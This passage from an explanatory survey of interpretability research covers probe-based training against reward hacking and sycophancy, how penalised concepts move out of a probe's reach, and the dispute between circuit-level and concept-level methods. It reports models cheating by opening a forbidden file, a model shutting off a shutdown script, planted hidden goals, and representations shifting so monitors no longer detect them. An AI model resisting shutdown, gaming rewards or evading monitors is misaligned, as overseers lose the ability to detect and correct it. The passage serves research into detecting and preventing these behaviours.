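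Penalising a random direction had no effect on the cheating, so the result depends on the concept. Discarding every attempt that opened the file prevented cheating in only one of three training runs.

The honest scores on the number puzzles should be read with caution because the target was always the lowest number in the range. A model could learn to find it without using the file or gaining a skill it could use elsewhere. The chess results do not have this problem, but both tasks involve a file that the model was told to leave alone, so it may have learned to avoid forbidden files rather than to avoid cheating in general.

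A program could also detect this kind of cheating without looking inside the model, by checking whether it opened the file. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* argues that probes add little in such cases, and that the subtler cheating where they would help rarely arises in training. Fel and colleagues compared their method with ordinary rewards, a random direction and discarded attempts, but not with a direct penalty for opening the file.

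The models were small, roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems according to Booth's TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Fel told TIME that he expects larger models to have cleaner representations, which would make the method easier to apply. The paper leaves open whether its results hold at that scale.

### Concepts a model may hold but should not use

For cheating, the aim is to stop the model from doing something. In other cases, a model may need to represent a concept but shouldn't base its decisions on it. A program that screens job applications, for example, may register an applicant's gender as long as this doesn't affect the score. Fel and colleagues call this a restriction on reliance, and one of their measures of it is

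reliance = (g·u) × (a·u)

Here a is the activation, u is the unit direction for the concept, and g is the gradient of the output with respect to a. The first factor is how much the output depends on the concept, and the second is how strongly the concept is present. Training adds the square of their product to the loss.

They used this penalty on sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B. One stage of its training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, makes the model more likely to give in when a user wrongly disputes a factual answer. A language model classified less than 1 per cent of the training examples as sycophantic, and removing the pairs that most activated a sycophancy probe hardly reduced the effect. Penalising reliance on the sycophancy direction kept sycophancy close to its level before this stage and preserved the benchmark gains from training. The penalty also worked in models with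 13 and 32 billion weights. Preventative steering had moderate success, while several other ways of measuring reliance failed.

The product can reach zero in two ways. If g·u becomes 0, the model still represents the concept but no longer uses it. If a·u becomes 0, the model no longer represents the concept along that direction. In an experiment with photos of birds, penalizing the product made land and water backgrounds indistinguishable in the network's last layer, whereas penalizing g·u alone did not.

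### How a penalised concept can move

The main objection to all such training is that a concept can move out of the direction a probe reads and still affect the output. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation records that the model has seen a forbidden answer, and a probe reads that coordinate. A model that uses the answer has the activation (1,0) and receives a penalty. Training could teach the model not to look at the answer, but it could also move the record to the second coordinate, giving (0,1), and adjust the later layers to read it there. The model would then get the full reward for using the answer without a penalty. This can happen without any intention to hide, because training favours changes that raise the reward.

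Fel and colleagues studied how this happens in a small linear network. The network multiplies its input by a table of weights W to get an activation, a projection removes the original concept direction, and the output is a weighted sum of what remains. If Pw is the part of the output weights that survives the projection, training changes the column of W that encodes the concept at the rate

−Pw × average(error × concept)

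Suppose Pw is (0,2). Without the concept, the network's prediction errors correlate with it, so the average might be −0.5. The rate is then (0,1), and the concept starts to grow back along the second coordinate. The regrowth starts at once because the formula does not depend on how much of the concept has already returned. The regrowth also follows a direction that the output already uses for legitimate information, so removing the concept again can damage that information.

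An obvious remedy is to keep finding and removing the new direction. The researchers tried this in a small nonlinear network, with one run per setting. When they updated the direction every 20 steps or more, the concept returned, and a new linear probe could recover it with an R² of at least 0.90. When they updated it every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe could recover almost nothing (R² of at most 0.014), but a nonlinear probe could still recover the concept almost perfectly (0.99). The network was also still using the concept, since its accuracy was 80 per cent and could have reached only 65 per cent without it.

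In the second case, the network had stored something close to the product of the concept and another feature. Reading the concept then requires a nonlinear step, as does reading the colour of a disc in the Othello network. A later layer can perform this step.

The same thing happened in DINOv2, a much larger image model. After the researchers applied a standard concept-erasure method at a middle layer, linear probes at that layer identified a photo's background at best barely better than chance, while a nonlinear probe had a ranking score above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could identify the background again.

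### Testing the probes after training

Fel and colleagues tested whether concepts had moved in their language models by first applying the original probe, unchanged, to the trained model. They then trained a new linear probe at the same layer. If that also failed, they could try a nonlinear probe, another layer or a separate model that reads only the text.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers used the probe in training. When the probe's reading affects only the reward, training makes attempts with low readings more likely, which mainly changes what the model does. If gradients also pass through the probe, training directly adjusts the weights to lower the reading for the same text. The table gives balanced accuracy for cheating and ranking scores for the other two concepts.

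| Concept | How the probe was used | Original probe before | Original probe after | New linear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Reward only | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Cheating | With gradients | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness | Reward only | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | – |
| Harmfulness | With gradients | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Sycophancy | Reliance penalty | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

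All the versions stopped the cheating, including the one that ruined the original probe, so a developer who looked only at behaviour would not have noticed the difference. In these experiments the concepts mostly moved to places where a new linear probe could find them.

However, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a small model can learn to shift its activations away from a probe even when the probe affects only the reward. Keeping gradients out of the probe therefore seems to reduce this risk but not remove it.

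The researchers tested for cheating by running the original model's transcripts through the trained models and checking whether the probes still recognised the cheating. A model that had learned a new way to cheat could pass this test. Training a new probe also requires labelled examples, which are easy to get when cheating means opening a file. But the lie-detector studies found that getting reliable labels is much of the difficulty in detecting deception.

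The harmfulness experiment used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal direction. A frozen copy of each original model processed the answers, and the reward depended only on the copy's activations along its harmfulness direction. Because the copy was frozen, training could not change how it represented harmfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the models then refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe requests.

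With longer training, the answers to harmful requests turned into long moralising passages or strings of refusals, and the two models answered only 40 and 58 per cent of safe requests. The original probe still worked. Training had changed the text instead of the representation, so the developer could still monitor the concept, but the models were much less useful. Each setting had only one training run.

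### Giving a concept a fixed place

A developer could decide before training where a concept should be represented in the network, instead of looking for it afterward. Concept bottleneck models do this for every concept they use. The network first predicts a value for each named concept, then computes its answer from those values. A bird classifier might first estimate whether a bird has webbed feet and a hooked beak, then use those estimates to name the species.

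The cost is that training requires labels for all the concepts, as Fraser and Wielopolski point out in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025). Nobody could write a complete list for a general language model. Their own method fixes the place of a few concepts and lets the rest arrange themselves. It scales each activation z to length 1 and, for the few examples labelled with the concept, adds

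anchor loss = 1 − z·v

where v is the direction chosen for the concept. If v is (1,0,0,0), an activation of (0.6,0.8,0,0) has a loss of 0.4. Another term in the loss keeps activations from crowding together.

Fraser and Wielopolski tested the method on tiny networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and rebuild it. They labelled about 83 of 96,064 training samples as red, and all 60 networks in each experiment put red in the intended place. In the best four-number network, projecting out the red direction raised the error for red from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 error from outputting mid-grey. The other colours they listed were unaffected.

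Deleting the weights for that dimension permanently removed red but also ruined cyan, which had come to use the same dimension. In a second design, the researchers pushed all samples away from the red dimension while pulling the labelled ones towards it. Deletion then raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the other colours unchanged. The researchers chose these networks for their selectivity, so deletion would probably be somewhat less precise in an average network.

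Red is a much simpler concept than deception, because three numbers determine it. Training also never rewarded the networks for moving red elsewhere. In the linear network that Fel and colleagues studied, the concept re-formed in a new direction as soon as the task rewarded it, and an anchored concept might do the same if later training penalised it.

Anchoring also requires the developer to identify the right concept before training. Researchers initially chose the wrong concepts for the Othello board, and anchoring cannot protect against dangers that nobody anticipated.

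Other models can help name the concepts. In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one model list the objects in robots' training scenes and another rate how dangerous each was. They then found a direction for each concept in the trained robot model and weakened the dangerous ones while it ran, which they report cut successful attacks by more than 70 per cent. They argue that this method suits robots because physics limits how many concepts are dangerous, which is not true of a chatbot.

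Fel and colleagues used a language model to choose which concepts to penalise in a chest X-ray classifier. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, but every training image of one also showed the drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier trained on these images was right only 33 per cent of the time on its worst group of patients, compared with 56 per cent after training on balanced images. The language model examined features from a sparse autoencoder and picked those that were not themselves evidence of the disease, including drains, electrode leads and text in the margins. Penalising reliance on the resulting directions brought accuracy on the worst group to 56 per cent or higher in several cases, though each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes the score by 4 points.

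## The dispute over starting from neurons or from concepts

Fel and colleagues trained models against cheating and sycophancy by choosing a concept, finding a direction for it and penalising the model along that direction. They did not need to know how the network computes anything. Other researchers think safety requires that knowledge, so they want to reverse-engineer networks by identifying the neurons and circuits behind each behaviour. This is what most people mean by mechanistic interpretability.

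In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for more mechanistic interpretability research and hoping for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A month later, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), whose author has worked on representation engineering, argued that this approach is mistaken. It gives three reasons: scientists understand complex systems best at a high level, a short explanation of a huge model must leave out rare cases, and mechanistic research has achieved almost nothing. It recommends starting from whole concepts spread over many neurons, and adds that an MRI scan also works this way, because it shows which brain regions are active without tracing thoughts from neuron to neuron.

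### Choosing a level

According to AI Frontiers, a neural network, like the weather or the human mind, has so many weakly interacting parts that its important properties appear only at a higher level. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

These analogies are a good argument against starting too low, but they don't show which level suits a neural network. Biologists don't start from subatomic particles either, yet they learn a great deal from cells and molecules. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Neel Nanda uses biology as his model for mechanistic interpretability. Training, like evolution, produces a messy structure that nobody designed, but researchers can still learn much about it. Networks are also easier to examine than the weather or a brain, because researchers can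 read every weight and activation exactly.

A high-level description works when a few quantities predict what a system will do next without the details of its parts, as temperature and pressure do for the air in a room. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a concept like refusal is such a quantity. Refusal looked like one in 2024, but later studies separated a model's recognition of harm from its tendency to refuse.

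The article's most specific evidence is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. The author infers that we learn less from single components than from how they are organised. But redundancy would have the same effect. Suppose two components each add 3 to a score, and the model refuses a request when the score is above 2. Removing either component leaves a score of 3, so the model still refuses and each component looks unimportant. Someone who knew about both could predict that removing the pair would stop the refusals. Redundancy makes circuits hard to find, but it also complicates work with concepts. In the Othello network, researchers had to repeat their edits at several layers for a similar reason.

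### Explanations that leave out rare cases

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a kilobyte could describe everything the model does, developers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. A short explanation must therefore omit a lot, and an AI Frontiers article predicts that it will omit the rare cases, where systems are most likely to fail dangerously. The article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

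The argument is convincing for an explanation of a whole model, but weaker for a single mechanism, because describing a mechanism can take far fewer words than listing the facts it uses. For example, "find the state that contains the city, then find that state's capital" describes a computation in one line, no matter how many cities the model has learned about.

The same argument counts against concept directions. A direction in Llama-2-7B consists of 4,096 numbers, and researchers often compute it from a few hundred examples. Barez and colleagues warn that a vector that reduces toxic language on standard tests may fail on new slang or in other languages. When this happens, no error message alerts the developer. Gemma's factuality direction failed this way when its readings on chakras reversed.

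A defender of concept directions could answer that a direction isn't meant to explain the model. The whole network still runs during steering, so the details that handle rare cases remain in place, and a monitor only needs to be right often enough, which a developer can measure. This answer is reasonable when the developer has examples to measure with, but it doesn't help with cases that nobody has thought to collect, which are the article's concern. The article's argument is therefore a reason to distrust any short description of a model, and it doesn't favor directions over circuits.

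### The record up to 2025

The article's list of failures begins with feature visualisation, a method from 2015 that generates pictures to show what activates a neuron in an image classifier. The pictures were often too strange to interpret, and many neurons responded to unrelated things. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter for a decision, but some barely changed when researchers set several of the network's layers to random values. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded most to different kinds. A DeepMind team spent months identifying the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but the components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. The list ends with sparse autoencoders, which had just done worse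 than a simple probe at detecting harmful requests.

Saliency maps are weak evidence here. They relate a model's output to its input, and Barez and colleagues classify them separately from mechanistic methods. The BERT and Chinchilla cases are better evidence because in both, an explanation that fitted one set of inputs did not fit another.

The list also leaves out successes. Two months before the article appeared, Anthropic had traced circuits in Claude while it completed a rhyme. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found that it was already representing "rabbit" before it began the next line. They had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of that line.

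Nanda told 80,000 Hours about an auditing game in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it. Most teams did, and the fastest had a sparse autoencoder. The researchers had planted the goal, so the game doesn't show that the method would find one that arose by accident. In June 2025, a month after the article, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* reported the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o and suggested using such patterns as an early warning during training.

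These successes make it hard to accept the article's judgement that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", but they aren't clear evidence for starting from neurons and circuits rather than concepts. OpenAI's researchers used an autoencoder to find a feature that nobody had named in advance, then steered with it as one would with any concept direction. Representation engineering also has a mixed record. In AxBench, linear artificial tomography steered slightly worse than autoencoder features, and prompting worked better than both.

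### Judging methods by practical tasks

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. Its projects now start from a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe. The researchers turn the problem into a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that should show whether they are making progress. They then try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and use more complicated ones only if these fail.

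The change came partly from the team's experience with autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active features. In hindsight, the researchers couldn't say how a lower reconstruction error was useful, and they learned more from trying to detect harmful requests.

In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being switched off while solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal. It learned that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished them all, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, it complied every time. They didn't need to analyze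 neurons or activations, but the method worked only because the model's reasoning revealed the confusion.

Nanda has also changed his mind about what interpretability can guarantee. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers could be confident a model isn't deceptive only if they understood so much of it that the rest was too small to contain any deception. He no longer expects interpretability to reach that point, and doubts that any other approach will. He used to think the field had a low chance of producing enormous benefits, but now thinks moderate benefits are likely, so he still wants substantial investment in it.

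Critics of the new strategy fear that judging research by task performance will displace work aimed at understanding models. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than prompting but has to beat it on the chosen task, so a project that teaches researchers something about the model without improving the score is likely to end. The critics also point out that a verbalizer might help with an audit even though nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, or whether the sentence describes anything in the activation. Others add that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their discoveries would be useful for.

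The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and wants some researchers to pursue it, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. The team limits the time it spends on its own exploratory projects and aims to see the first signs of progress in about two weeks. A task can also test understanding directly. In the auditing game, for example, teams could succeed only by working out which goal the model had. Such tests answer the critics when researchers already know what to ask, but are less of an answer for discoveries that would change the questions.

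### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the resulting picture can mislead. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which shows the program's entire state and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may only be pretending to share its developer's aims. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from today's, and he argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

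He thinks researchers can measure progress even without an exact definition of full understanding. To test an explanation of a feature, for example, they can use it to predict when the feature is active, replace the feature's real activity with the predictions, and check whether the model still performs well. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones.

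Gao's best example of progress is the weight-sparse transformer, which he and his colleagues trained from scratch with most of its weights fixed at zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes it much easier to follow a computation backwards. Tracing a result back three steps would involve up to a billion paths if each neuron had 1,000 inputs, but only up to 64 if each had four.

In 2022 researchers published a circuit for a simple language task in an ordinary transformer. It contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. According to Gao, the weight-sparse networks perform tasks of similar difficulty with about six channels and neurons. A person can often understand one of these smaller circuits in a day. Researchers tested them by setting everything outside the circuit to its average value over the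 full range of training text, and the circuit still did its task.

These results come from small networks built to be interpretable. Gao hopes eventually to produce an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and to link sparse networks to parts of existing networks. He admits that neurons picked at random from his networks are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, and that full understanding may be impossible.

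One reply to Gao's essay argues that fully understanding a large model is impossible because no person could hold all its detail in mind. Answering a single question about the model seems more manageable, but being certain of the answer would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. This is a serious difficulty for safety, where the questions tend to be about what a model will never do. Another reply supports Gao, arguing that practical methods usually find a signal and then optimise against it, which rewards a model for hiding the signal, as happened with some of the probes used in training. Methods based on understanding the whole computation might be harder to evade, but nobody yet understands a useful model well enough to test this.

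### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders because they believed single neurons mixed too many concepts to be interpretable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the entries of the update that an MLP adds to the residual stream, where no single entry has special significance. Using the neurons inside the MLP instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

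They tested the idea on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The score is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two verbs. To find the neurons responsible, they compared each sentence with a version in which the subject changed number, and calculated

attribution = (activity in the original − activity in the altered sentence) × slope

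The slope is how much the score changes per unit of the neuron's activity, in a simplified version of the network that behaves linearly around that sentence. If a neuron's activity is 2 for "parents" and 0.5 for "parent", and the slope is 0.4, its attribution is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest attributions.

To check a circuit, they set all the other neurons to their average activity and measured

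faithfulness = (score with the circuit − baseline) / (score of the full model − baseline)

where the baseline is the score with every neuron at its average. If the full model scores 5, the baseline is 1 and the circuit alone scores 4.6, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should bring the score down to the baseline. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

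Arora and colleagues then asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital, which matched groups that Anthropic had found in Claude with a more elaborate method. Changing the activity of any group except the one for "state" altered the model's first choice of answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of a set of 50 such questions.

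The researchers selected the 23 neurons in these tidy groups by hand, so the other 234 may be less clear. They also acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Even in a small circuit, a neuron may have more than one meaning. A neuron that helps to choose "are" could do something unrelated in a text about chemistry, and changing it would then have side effects that a grammar test can't detect.

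### A neuron for cats and cars

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire makes the stronger claim that most neurons have one main meaning. He earlier helped establish the opposite view, partly through a well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues explained such neurons by superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata says the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell.

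Cammarata thinks that most neurons that appear to have several meanings start with one and develop related ones, a process he calls recursive generalisation. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr" and also to strings of seemingly random characters in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found that they contained words with "pr".

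The Hindustan Times reports that in 2023 Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now judges that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. For Qwen3 32B, a newer model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Mowshowitz warns against treating the change from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like improvement. The models, tools and standard all differ. Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

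People can find something in common between almost any two things if they try hard enough, so a proposed meaning for a neuron is convincing only if it predicts how the neuron responds to inputs that weren't used to come up with that meaning. The V-shape account does fairly well by this standard, since it covers pool tables as well as animals and rules out rounded objects. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda finds the work interesting but thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look like mixtures.

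Nanda's other objection is that parts that look harmless may do something dangerous together, even if every label is correct. He told the Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons and far more combinations of three or more, so nobody can check them one by one.

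Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates. Each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword, so explaining the whole network may be easier than explaining one part. He considers a concept such as "deception" a useful first description, but expects it to consist of smaller parts that matter for safety and that researchers will discover only by examining the neurons. The studies of refusal give him some support, since what looked like one direction turned out to involve several. But researchers found those several directions by comparing directions, without explaining any neurons.

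### Whose concepts, and how many explanations

People used to call the InceptionV1 neuron a detector of cats and cars, and Cammarata now calls it a detector of V shapes, but its behavior hasn't changed. Barez and colleagues ask more generally whether such labels describe the network or the people studying it. Researchers also have some choice in the level of description, because they can explain the same circuit by the information that attention moves between tokens or by a simpler form of its weight tables. People who start from concepts choose them before examining the network, as the Othello researchers did with black and white discs. Those who start from neurons use units already in the network, but a person or another model still has to label them.

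Researchers who use autoencoders or weight-sparse transformers face a further problem, because they study a substitute network instead of the original. The two networks can produce the same output by different methods, so finding no deception circuit in the substitute doesn't show that the original has none. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by working with the model's own neurons. But any analysis that covers only part of a model could also miss a circuit in the rest. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers say how much they examined, for instance that they found no deception circuit among the 10 per cent of components with the highest attribution scores. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who pioneered research on circuits, has suggested that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", a remark quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of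 Something Grown*.

Several explanations can also fit the same evidence. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, such as combining two shuffles into one. In 2023 researchers explained the networks' method using representation theory, which turns each shuffle into a table of numbers so that shuffles can be combined by multiplying their tables. A year later others called that account incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, which are families of related shuffles. In 2025 a third group showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one that included them. Researchers could inspect every weight in these tiny networks. For a large language model, an explanation that fits all the current evidence is even less likely to be final.

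Suppose a layer computes 2a + b, and a and b are equal in every text that researchers have. The formulas 3a and 3b then both fit the data. But if researchers raise a by 1 and hold b fixed, the output rises by 2, while 3a gives a rise of 3 and 3b gives no rise, so both formulas are wrong. This mistake matters only to a developer who needs to change one quantity without the other, because all three formulas give a rise of 3 when a and b both rise by 1.
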